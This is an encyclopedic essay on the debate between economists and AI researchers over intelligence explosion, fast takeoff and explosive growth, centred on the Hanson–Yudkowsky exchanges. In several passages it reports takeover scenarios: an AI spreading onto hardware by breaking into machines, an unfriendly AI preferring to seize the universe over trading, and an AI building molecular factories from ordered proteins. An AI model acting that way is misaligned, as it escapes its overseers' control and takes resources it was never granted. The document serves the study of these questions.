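# The disagreement between economists and AI researchers over superintelligence

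## What is in dispute: superintelligence, intelligence explosion and explosive growth

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Since 2008, economists and AI researchers have argued about whether such machines will come, how quickly they would follow the first AI of roughly human ability, and how they would affect economic growth. The debate has taken place in blogs, public panels, forecasting studies and podcasts. The idea behind the debate dates from the 1960s.

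### Good's argument

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later writers leave out this condition, but the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Good also thought it "more probable than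 not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) spelled out the reasoning. Suppose people design a machine more intelligent than any person. It is a better designer than they are, so it can build a machine more intelligent than the best they could build. Since they built it, it can build one more intelligent than itself. The same holds for its successor, and so on. Chalmers broke the argument into three premises: there will be AI of human level; within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human; and within decades of that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers allowed that "defeaters" could prevent this, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate decision to stop. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has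 to deny at least one of the premises.

The weak point in Good's reasoning is the size of the steps. Each machine may be better than the last, but the total improvement may still be limited if the steps keep shrinking. If each machine improves on its predecessor by half as much as the predecessor improved on the one before, the total gain never reaches twice the first step. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and a leading advocate of Good's thesis, illustrated the point with a nuclear reactor. Whether the reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron sets free. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes.

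Yudkowsky described three corresponding futures for AI. If each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one, because each further step needs exponentially more computing power, the result is a "fizzle". If each gain leads to a slightly larger one, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, as earlier inventions did. If each gain leads to a much larger one, the first system to reach that point improves itself far past everyone else. Yudkowsky said the reactor is only an illustration. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate in advance when the pile would go critical, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how hard it is to improve a mind.

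### Four separate claims

Debates about Good's argument tend to run four claims together.

One disputed claim is that AI will surpass people at nearly everything. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a milestone on the way, is AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a person can do. Superintelligence lies well beyond AGI, though authors differ on how far. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines it as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Forecasts vary widely with the wording of such definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by its human authors, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 when the question was about machines outperforming people at every task,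 and 2116 when it was about the full automation of labour.

Another claim is that AI will speed up its own improvement. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the work of building better AI, which then does that work better still. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly, for anything from slight help to full automation, and includes cases in which the gains soon dwindle. An intelligence explosion is a stronger form, in which progress speeds up so sharply that capabilities soon far exceed the human level. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes it as years of advances compressed into months or less. The paper concentrates on software because a company can use an improved AI system for research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

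A further claim is that all this will happen suddenly and in one place. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson use "foom" to mean a very fast takeoff by a single AI system or project. A fast takeoff need not happen in one place, since many companies could share in it, and one laboratory could also pull ahead over a decade. Sarma and colleagues report a definition by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would be much faster than today's growth, at which output takes more than two decades to double.

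The fourth claim is that the economy will be transformed soon after. This depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, and on bottlenecks, tasks that remain slow or costly and so limit total output even if everything else becomes cheap. Productivity gains appeared across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power, and the larger kind of change is what shows up in national output.

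Some people accept only some of these claims. Hanson accepts superhuman AI but denies that one project would outgrow the rest of the world. Some researchers expect AI to take over AI research completely but think superintelligence would still take another decade or more, because ideas get harder to find or because hardware and data limit progress. One can also consistently expect a rapid takeoff inside the laboratories and a slow response outside them. Sarma and colleagues note that some consider this combination especially worrying, because outsiders would see little of the takeoff until the companies released their systems.

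The economic claim can hold even without superintelligence. In a 1998 paper, Hanson modelled an economy in which computers run copies of human brains, so that anyone with money for hardware can buy skilled labour. Yudkowsky points out that output in this model doubles within months although no worker is smarter than a human. Growth is fast because the workers are cheap and quick to make. Yudkowsky therefore insists that an intelligence explosion and an economic speed-up are separate theses, so evidence for one may not be evidence for the other. Some of the claims do depend on each other. A single project could hardly outpace the rest of the world within months unless its AI were improving itself, so doubts about self-improvement weaken the case for foom much more than they weaken a forecast of fast growth from plentiful machine labour.

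### Growth rates, doubling times and productivity

Output that grows at a constant yearly rate *g* doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. That is 35 years at 2% growth, about 23 at 3%, and 2.6 at 30%. Over a decade, an economy becomes 22% larger if it grows at 2% a year and nearly fourteen times as large if it grows at 30%.

Explosive growth commonly means growth of 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the world's present rate. Davidson (2021) set that threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. The report describes two historical trends that support different forecasts. In the most advanced economies, output per person has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year for about 150 years. Over ten thousand years, however, the growth of total world output has accelerated. It took thousands of years to go from 0.03%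 a year to 0.3%, and only a few hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 30%. The older figures are much less reliable, and Davidson gives more weight to the steady 2% when predicting the near future.

Economists usually attribute output growth to more labour, more capital (machines, buildings, computers) and growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is whatever the first two do not explain. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year while capital grows by 3% and labour by 1%. If capital has a weight of one third in production and labour two thirds, they account for about 1.7 points of growth, and TFP for the other 1.3. Nobody measures TFP directly, and although better technology raises it, so does anything else that gets more output from the same inputs.

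Many forecasts of AI's effect are expressed in percentage points of annual growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, list estimates from 0.07 to 1.3 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. Adding the highest of these to growth of 2% would cut the doubling time from 35 years to about 21. That would be a great success by the standards of economic policy, but it would fall far short of explosive growth.

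Growth of 30% a year, if it held steady, would still be exponential: the percentage stays the same and so does the doubling time. Good's feedback loop suggests a different pattern, in which the percentage itself keeps rising. Ord sets out the standard way of writing this. Let *A* stand for the capability of AI, and let its rate of improvement depend on its present level:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

The exponent *r* measures returns. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes twenty years, the next takes ten, then five, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would be complete by year forty. Mathematicians call that end point a singularity and this pattern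 hyperbolic growth.

Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. The claim is that a hyperbola might describe growth well for a while, perhaps across a huge range of capabilities, before some physical or practical limit slows it. Ord also shows that the usual equation makes singularities look easier to reach than they are. If the speed of improvement is proportional to *A* log *A*, growth stays faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity at any date. A singularity also requires the time between one AI system and its improved successor to shrink towards zero. If building and testing a successor always took at least three months, capability could still rise very fast, but it could not reach infinity in finite time, however large each improvement was.

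In several of these models, *A* stands for how efficiently AI uses computing power, because intelligence is hard to measure. Such a model describes a rapidly growing workforce of AI researchers, each about as able as a human one. Ord regards it as a model of a "labour explosion" and thinks a proper model of an *intelligence* explosion is still missing.

### What AI can do at the end of 2026

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would be a surprise. The prospect now looks much closer. In 2026 AI produced a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns quantum speed-ups, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In the same year OpenAI used AI to construct a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. AI also translated Bun, a 500,000-line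 software project, from one programming language into another in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues, who list these feats, estimate that the effective computing power behind AI has been growing about tenfold a year, because each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms make it three times as effective. These feats do not show that AI is superior at nearly every cognitive task, but the people who now call superintelligence a serious prospect are extrapolating from machines that already do original research, whereas Good had no such machines to extrapolate from in 1965.

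### Economists and AI researchers

Sorting people into two professions takes some judgment. Karger and colleagues recruited economists for their survey who publish on AI, growth or technological change, along with a few famous ones. Their "AI experts" were research and engineering staff at AI companies and policy researchers at think tanks, some of whom may never have built an AI system. In public debate, the labels are used even more loosely. Hanson counts as an economist, and the AI researchers include both academic computer scientists and people such as Yudkowsky who work at independent institutes. Davidson fits neither label well, because he used economists' growth models to study a question raised by people worried about AI.

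AI researchers tend to forecast when a capability will first exist, and economists when it will change output or employment. Sarma and colleagues observe that someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide spread of growth forecasts largely to the fact that AI researchers expect AGI and economists, with a few notable exceptions, do not.

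The division between economists and AI researchers is a poor guide to what individuals think. Economists built the growth models in which AI makes output explode. Among AI researchers, François Chollet argues that diminishing returns and other constraints rule out a rapid escape from human control, a view that *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) contrasts with Yudkowsky's. Karger and colleagues found that views varied more within the groups they surveyed than between them. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) instead divide the field into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and trace the split to beliefs about how technology has changed societies in the past. They based this division on prominent writers' work and did not count how many people hold each view, but it has the advantage of grouping together economists and computer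 scientists who agree.

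## Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008–2011: could one AI project outgrow the world?

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University in Virginia. He had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. The two first debated the intelligence explosion in June, then returned to it at length in November and December, mostly in alternating posts. Carl Shulman, a researcher who shared many of Yudkowsky's concerns, and the economist James Miller contributed guest posts. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange, with a transcript of a live debate from 2011 and a summary by the researcher Kaj Sotala.

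On 18 November Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded system would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Two weeks later Yudkowsky made a stronger claim, calling a fast, local jump "likely" at some point, and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours. He said most critics objected to the speed, whereas Hanson objected to the idea that it would happen in one place.

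### The UberTool company

Hanson's opening post describes an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen the potential of computers before almost anyone else and led a skilled team for years, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because good tools require thousands of small insights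 as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have outgrown the world, but for a different reason, which was that most of the work of invention happens in brain processes that a mouse or word processor doesn't improve. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make people 20% more productive, but fighting the typewriter took up only a tenth as much of the work as he thought. The real gain would then be 2%, and little of it would go into designing the next computer. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates 1% of the progress it uses, making its own people 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%.

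Anyone who gives this reply concedes much of Hanson's point. No project can outgrow the world while it depends on the world for nearly all its technology. Yudkowsky claimed that an AI able to do the engineers' thinking would end that dependence, which no tool for human engineers could do.

### Growth modes and brain emulations

Hanson bases his own forecast on the long record of world output. In his account, the economy has grown at a steady rate for very long periods, and two rare transitions have each moved it to a much faster one. By his very rough estimates, output doubled every 225,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. The move to farming made growth 250 times as fast, and the move to industry made it 60 times as fast again. If another transition sped up growth by a factor of 60, output would double every three months; a factor of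 250 would shorten that to about three weeks. At an intermediate rate of one doubling a month, the economy would be some 4,000 times as large after a year.

Two ratios are little evidence to base a forecast on, and Hanson's published ranges vary accordingly. The summary that Yudkowsky quoted in the debate gives a doubling time of a week to a month. That is 180 to 780 times faster than a 15-year doubling, so the range is closer to the larger historical ratio and extends beyond it. By Yudkowsky's account, an earlier Hanson paper gave a month to a year. Hanson saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

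Because the growth record does not show who gets ahead, Hanson relied on a separate argument about how innovations spread. Early humans got far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy their better brains, which could spread only as humans multiplied. People could copy farming and manufacturing methods, so the pioneers of those transitions gained much smaller leads. Hanson listed about fifteen factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when past winners find it easier to win again. It narrows when rivals can see and copy one another's work, share technical standards, or buy their inputs from each other.

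Hanson thought the next transition would probably come from whole-brain emulation, scanning a particular person's brain in enough detail to run it as a program that thinks and talks like that person. Trend projections suggested this was two to six decades away. Hand-written AI seemed further off to him, since most veteran AI researchers he knew of thought it was many decades away.

Hanson described how he thought the race to build emulations would go. While a 1% chance of success cost a trillion dollars, nobody would pay for it. Once it cost less than a billion, dozens of groups would try. He doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead, because he could not imagine many different methods. The first emulations would be very expensive, and engineers would find some large savings early and many small ones later. Sales would begin when an emulation cost clearly less than a skilled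 worker's wage, though regulators and customers might take months or years to adapt. Emulations would then help to design better chips and emulations, and the whole economy would grow faster. The leading country might come to dominate as much as Britain once did, but its rivals would be growing too.

If output doubled every month in the new growth mode, a project that entered it a year before everyone else would grow 4,000-fold while the others barely grew. Hanson's conclusion therefore holds only if the leading project relies too much on suppliers, customers and other people's discoveries to enter that mode alone.

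Shulman attacked exactly this assumption. Once a project can run an emulated engineer for less than a human engineer's wage, it no longer has to hire people or work with competitors. It needs only computers. He put the process into a small model. Let *s* be the stock of knowledge about emulation, measured in researcher-years, *h* the project's hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

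d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

As knowledge makes emulations cheaper, a project can run more emulated researchers, who produce more knowledge. Shulman concluded that a large enough stock of hardware would turn steady progress into an explosion. A government could give the project millions of emulated workers by handing over the nation's server farms.

The equation supports a weaker conclusion. Multiplying *h* by ten makes the same sequence of improvements happen ten times as fast, but it does not change how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, which depends on how *e* rises with *s*. If returns diminish, they do so sooner. The speedup could still put one project far ahead, provided that nobody else can obtain the design or the hardware.

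Hanson called Shulman's argument "a basic economic confusion". He argued that a firm that makes emulations cheaply has a profitable product and therefore wealth, but anyone with wealth can invest in research. By using its own emulations, the firm also gives up the rent that others would have paid for them. Miller agreed, arguing that a rival that expected long-run profits could raise all the money it wanted from investors. Shulman answered that the leader would have the only working design, which investors' money could not buy, and that a firm could profit from a secret without selling it. He also thought that copies of one carefully chosen, loyal person would leak less than ordinary staff do. Hanson doubted this because twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

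They argued longest over whether whoever led in AI would use force. Shulman expected any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes to nationalise a firm with such a lead, and he expected a state with a secure lead to disarm the others. Hanson compared this to a paranoid rant and asked whether any social scientist found it remotely plausible, and Miller, who had just sided with Hanson on capital markets, said yes.

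### An AI that rewrites its own design

Yudkowsky's argument begins with the processes that produce improvements. Natural selection produced the human brain over hundreds of millions of years. People then used their brains to develop methods such as science, and used those methods to learn how gravity works and build better bridges. The brain itself hardly changed during this later history, and a modern physicist has the same brain regions as the first farmers. Discoveries have led to more discoveries, but none has yet given people better brains.

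An AI could break this pattern. Suppose a programmer asks an AI to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI itself uses the old method. It can install the new one and start the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky compared the change to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A bondholder who receives $10 a year and spends it has received $30 after three years, but one who buys more bonds with each payment earns interest on the interest as well.

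The loop does not guarantee an explosion, and Yudkowsky gave two examples of programs that stalled. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can also optimise itself. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, later passes may find a little more to improve, raising the total to 24% and then 24.8%, but never above 25%. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, used rules of thumb to solve problems and could revise those rules, including the rules for making rules. It designed fleets that won a championship in the war game Traveller. Then it stopped finding improvements, and Lenat could not get it going again.

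From such cases Yudkowsky inferred that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would require "exactly the right law of diminishing returns", which he thought very unlikely. The simplest mathematics does not support this. In the feedback equation that Ord sets out, d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, steady exponential growth does need *r* to be exactly 1. But at any value of *r* between zero and one, capability keeps doubling, with each doubling taking longer than the last, so it neither stalls nor explodes. If *r* is one half, for example, capability grows with the square of time, and each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. Yudkowsky did not think solving equations like these could really describe a self-improving AI, but that caution weakens his claim that steady growth is very unlikely as much as it weakens the objection.

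Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns would be high came from human evolution. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Human intelligence did not require a hundred times the computing power of a chimpanzee's, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. Natural selection, acting without foresight and at a roughly constant pressure, kept producing better brains with no visible slowdown. Yudkowsky argued that intelligent designers should do at least as well.

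This is reasonable evidence that the human level is not a ceiling. It is weaker evidence about the feedback loop. An intelligence explosion depends on how much each gain in intelligence helps in finding the next, and the fossil record cannot show this because better brains did not make natural selection better at designing brains. The gap between humans and chimpanzees also has more than one possible explanation. Yudkowsky himself mentioned that a person may have little more raw mental power than a chimpanzee and merely use it with less waste. Hanson stressed that humans copy one another's innovations, and if that ability explains most of the gap, the human case is an example of many minds accumulating knowledge together.

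Computer hardware gave Yudkowsky further reasons to expect a jump. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, and a processor in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. Hominid brains took around five million years to grow fivefold, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes by renting machines or breaking into them. Yudkowsky allowed that ten thousand times the computing power might make a mediocre AI only ten times as fast at finding improvements, but that could still be enough to make a slowly improving system's improvements self-sustaining.

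### Would the gains stay in one place?

Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to other AIs. Yudkowsky replied that the discoveries would be changes to the machinery of thought. People cannot install an improved piece of cortex, he argued, so they would be left out even if AIs traded improvements with one another.

That explains how AIs in general could leave humans behind, but not how one AI could outpace others that could run the same code. Yudkowsky explained this mainly by speed. He described a country with a one-day lead in emulation, in a world that already has advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). Within two hours, its emulated researchers might be running at a million times human speed. At that rate, each could do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day.

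Hanson objected that scenarios of this kind assume a small group can make everything it needs, which he traced to a habit of imagining the future as a self-sufficient tribe. In the 1970s many people expected everyone to share a few giant computers, because large machines were cheaper to run per calculation. Personal computers spread instead, and Hanson thought futurists had wrongly concluded that all production would become local. But modern manufacturers rely on distant suppliers and on skilled workers whose methods nobody has fully written down. When Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could order custom proteins by post and build its first molecular factories from them, Hanson remarked that this week-old machine would have to know enough to design an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's, starting from a few parcels.

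Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technological landscape. In a smooth one, nobody gets far ahead even if everyone keeps secrets. In a steeper one, the leader takes over if competitors hoard their discoveries but not if they share them. In one with cliffs, someone eventually makes a discovery that permits a takeover, however much everyone has shared until then. He put nanotechnology in the second kind and AI in the third. An unfriendly AI that made such a discovery would have little reason to trade, since it might value sharing at 10 units and taking the universe at 1,000.

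Hanson replied that people can treat any large technology as a total war, and that this belief can be self-fulfilling, because a group that expects its rivals to seize everything will refuse to share and will try to seize everything first. He wanted a reason specific to AI for expecting cliffs. Yudkowsky's payoffs do not provide one, because they describe what an AI would do after it had gained a decisive lead, and Hanson doubted that it would get that lead. Yudkowsky conceded that not every feedback loop is dangerous, saying that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Hanson took this as support for his view, since if most fooms are slow, someone has to show why a given one would be fast.

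### Which past cases to reason from

Much of the debate was about method. Hanson relied on ideas from the study of economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tested on many different events. Yudkowsky used his own theory of "optimization", meaning any process that finds rare good designs among a vast number of possible ones, as evolution and engineers do. Hanson thought Yudkowsky had to show why anyone should prefer an untested theory.

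In June Hanson had tried to test whether changes to the process of improvement matter most. If they do, he reasoned, the largest speed-ups in history should coincide with them. These changes were first natural selection and human culture, then cells and sex in biology, and writing and science among humans. The fossil record contains five dramatic events between 3.8 billion and 0.6 billion years ago, and perhaps two of them fit. Farming and industry fit badly. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Scientific thinking had arisen in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry came from networks of specialists, which became possible only when the economy was large and dense enough.

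Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to predict growth rates. He argued that population is a poor measure of how fast evolution is finding better designs, because a new kind of wolf may hunt 20% better and still leave fewer wolves if each one needs more food. Farming mattered to him because it led to cities, specialists and written records. He also denied that every important innovation must change the process of improvement, since such changes are rare and ordinary innovations can have huge effects. Hanson commented that if Yudkowsky could not connect his ideas to the historical record, he needed to connect them to some other data.

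Hanson has the stronger argument in this exchange, since a theory that fits any pattern of past speed-ups gains no support from history. But Yudkowsky had a good reply on a different point. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The trend had held for decades, but it was produced by human engineers who all thought at the same speed. If engineers who think a million times as fast take over the work, we can't predict the new pace from the old trend. Yudkowsky claimed to know only that progress should speed up, not by how much. The same objection applies to Hanson's growth modes, because people had much the same brains throughout both of his transitions, and the next one would change the kind of mind doing the work.

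But Hanson also believed that progress should speed up, and his forecast of monthly doublings was already a very large increase. Yudkowsky's argument about causes gives a reason to distrust Hanson's numbers, which could be too high or too low, but no reason to expect the speed-up to happen in a single machine.

### Architecture or accumulated knowledge

After EURISKO stalled, Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, one statement at a time. He had concluded that researchers overrated the general design of AI systems, and that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible. He reasoned that if a capable mind consists mostly of many separate pieces of knowledge, no single discovery about design would make one project's AI suddenly superior, and competitors could gather or buy knowledge too.

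Yudkowsky thought Cyc worthless. He argued that if someone replaced all its English words with random symbols, nothing in the system would connect the symbols to the world. He added that even a chimpanzee, whose brain is vastly more sophisticated than Cyc, lacks the machinery to understand that Paris is the capital of France. A trainer can only teach it to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is-capital-of" and "France". Hanson answered that computers already did many things chimpanzees cannot learn, and that nobody knew which weak ability would lead to stronger ones.

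In a February 2010 post, Hanson made the same case with cities. By one estimate, the land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, not counting the buildings, mainly because people wanted to be near the other people there. Anyone with a deep theory of how cities work could design a better one, sell the land for trillions, and use the profits to improve the theory. Nobody fears this, because a good city depends on getting many details right, which a single insight can't do, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds.

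Hanson's comparison of minds to cities explains his view well but does not prove it. He gave no evidence that minds resemble cities more than they resemble, for example, aircraft, where a few principles of lift and control made a sudden difference. Yudkowsky had shown only that knowledge is useless without suitable machinery, not how much knowledge such machinery would still need. Language models have since absorbed far more knowledge than Cyc held, without hand-coding, which is relevant to both men's positions.

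### Jane Street, June 2011

The two men debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand, and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Twenty fewer people took a side the second time, so more people seem to have become unsure than switched sides. In a comment on the recording, *hanson debating yudkowsky jun 2011*, a listener who had leaned towards Hanson from the start judged him far more effective because he restated each of Yudkowsky's arguments before answering it.

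The motion left out much of the blog debate. Both sides could accept superhuman machines and much faster growth and still vote differently. Hanson wrote afterwards that the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general would prove to be. If there are a few enormous ones, the team that finds the first can build an AI that finds the second before anyone else, and so on. But if there are thousands of modest ones, no team finds more than a small share. In 2008 he had guessed that insights follow something like a power law, with many that help on narrow problems and a few that help widely. That distribution includes some very large insights, so Hanson had to assume that these are too rare, or leak too soon, for one project to outgrow everyone else.

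### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky restated his case in economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what return an AI gets from investing its thinking in becoming better at thinking. In the "fizzle" case, where this return is low, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one and would not be worth building.

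The paper adds a point about timing that was missing from the posts. In the Chicago reactor, about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, as the products of earlier fissions decayed. The reaction would have died out without them, and waiting for them kept the growth slow enough for Fermi to control. If the prompt neutrons, those released immediately, had reached the same multiplication factor on their own, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Each gain would have been the same size but would have come sooner. Software improvements also bring their gains quickly, and Yudkowsky expected them to continue until the AI could design its own molecular machinery and no longer had to wait for chip factories.

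Yudkowsky attributed the middle scenario, a gradual speed-up, to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. In this scenario, the world economy contributes far more to AI research than any single AI does, even after AIs reach the human level. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns, so that evidence from evolution, chess programs or computer chips could rule out some of the curves. He did not expect the exercise to show when an intelligence explosion would happen.

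The proposal would make the dispute more measurable, and economists later built formal growth models with similar curves. But high returns alone would not answer Hanson. A return curve describes how much an AI gains from its own improvements, not whether a rival can have the same improvements a month later, which depends on secrecy, standards, patents and trade.

### Caplan's doubts about superintelligence

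When the book appeared in 2013, Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist of Hanson's at George Mason, responded on the economics website Econlib. He agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and in many places. But he was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all, and he gave two reasons for doubt.

Caplan's first point was that intelligent creatures do not make themselves more intelligent. He argued that adults with high IQs do not get smarter over the years, and neither do those who study intelligence for a living, though they should be the most able to do so.

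Readers replied under the post that such people can't edit their own brains, whereas programmers edit software all the time. This is a strong answer to Caplan, whose evidence concerns minds that lack this access. Anyone who builds a human-level AI will have done so by improving a less capable system, so a method of improvement will already exist, and the AI will be able to work on that method.

His other reason was that self-reinforcing processes in the real world level off, so each gain in intelligence should be smaller than the last. Diminishing returns make an unlimited explosion unlikely, but if the process levels off high enough, machines could still become far more capable than any person. One reader noted that inexpensive chess programs already had ratings above 3,000, while the greatest human champions had reached about 2,800. Chess programs may level off too, but they did not slow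 down at the human level. Another reader observed that a mind with human abilities that ran a hundred times as fast would be a huge improvement and would not require a runaway process.

Caplan described the remaining disagreement as a difference in defaults. Yudkowsky's was "This time it's different", and Caplan's was "I'll believe it when I see it". Hanson expected a break with all of industrial history because such breaks had happened before, so his position fits neither description.

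## Hanson's position since 2011, and how it has fared

When the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Hanson read it along with a few dozen reviews and complained on his blog that hardly anyone discussed the premise he doubted. Bostrom thought that a human-level AI would probably become superintelligent within a few years at most, perhaps within hours, and that the first project to get there would probably end up controlling the world. Hanson accepted the prospect of superhuman machines but could not see how one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could go, within weeks, from losing to a single person to overpowering everybody.

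Hanson objected that the rest of the world is trying to improve software too. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, it helps people outside the project as well as those inside. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it would earn nothing from them and have less money to grow. Hanson pictured a capable mind as thousands of modules, each good at some part of mental work. To innovate much better than everyone else, a project would need better versions of thousands of them, which he thought was far beyond a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons. He compared the idea to what someone in the year 1000 might have imagined on hearing that "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal: a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and threatening the town with it. He allowed an exception for brain emulation, where the team that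 completed the first one might make a sudden gain because an almost finished emulation is of little use.

The argument is weakest on secrecy. A firm can sell access to last year's AI and keep this year's for its own researchers, so it earns revenue without giving rivals its best tool. While the firm stays ahead, the feedback is stronger inside it than outside.

### AlphaGo Zero

As an AI researcher, Hanson had never seen a choice of architecture, the overall design of a system, make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. Foom depends on such a difference. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the small team starts its explosion by finding one big innovation in software architecture (passage reprinted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*).

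In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented a program that looked like a counterexample. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It used one neural network where its predecessor had two, and became superhuman after three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side. He argued that players had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind got a stronger program without using any of it. DeepMind also didn't need to buy specialised parts from a market of suppliers. And within about two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being so strong that nobody bothered to compete with them, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against this speed.

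Hanson replied that he had never denied that simple, general and powerful tools exist. Computer science already had many, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and they had long beaten people at particular tasks. AlphaGo Zero added one more. He expected a system as broad as the world economy to need complicated combinations of such tools, in which the details matter more than the overall design. He agreed that nobody could easily prove either view wrong.

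Unlike running a business or testing a drug, Go has fixed rules and lets a computer play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection, writing that people had the same fixed rules and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. This is a good argument about how fast machines learn where such practice is possible, but it leaves open how much of the economy is like that.

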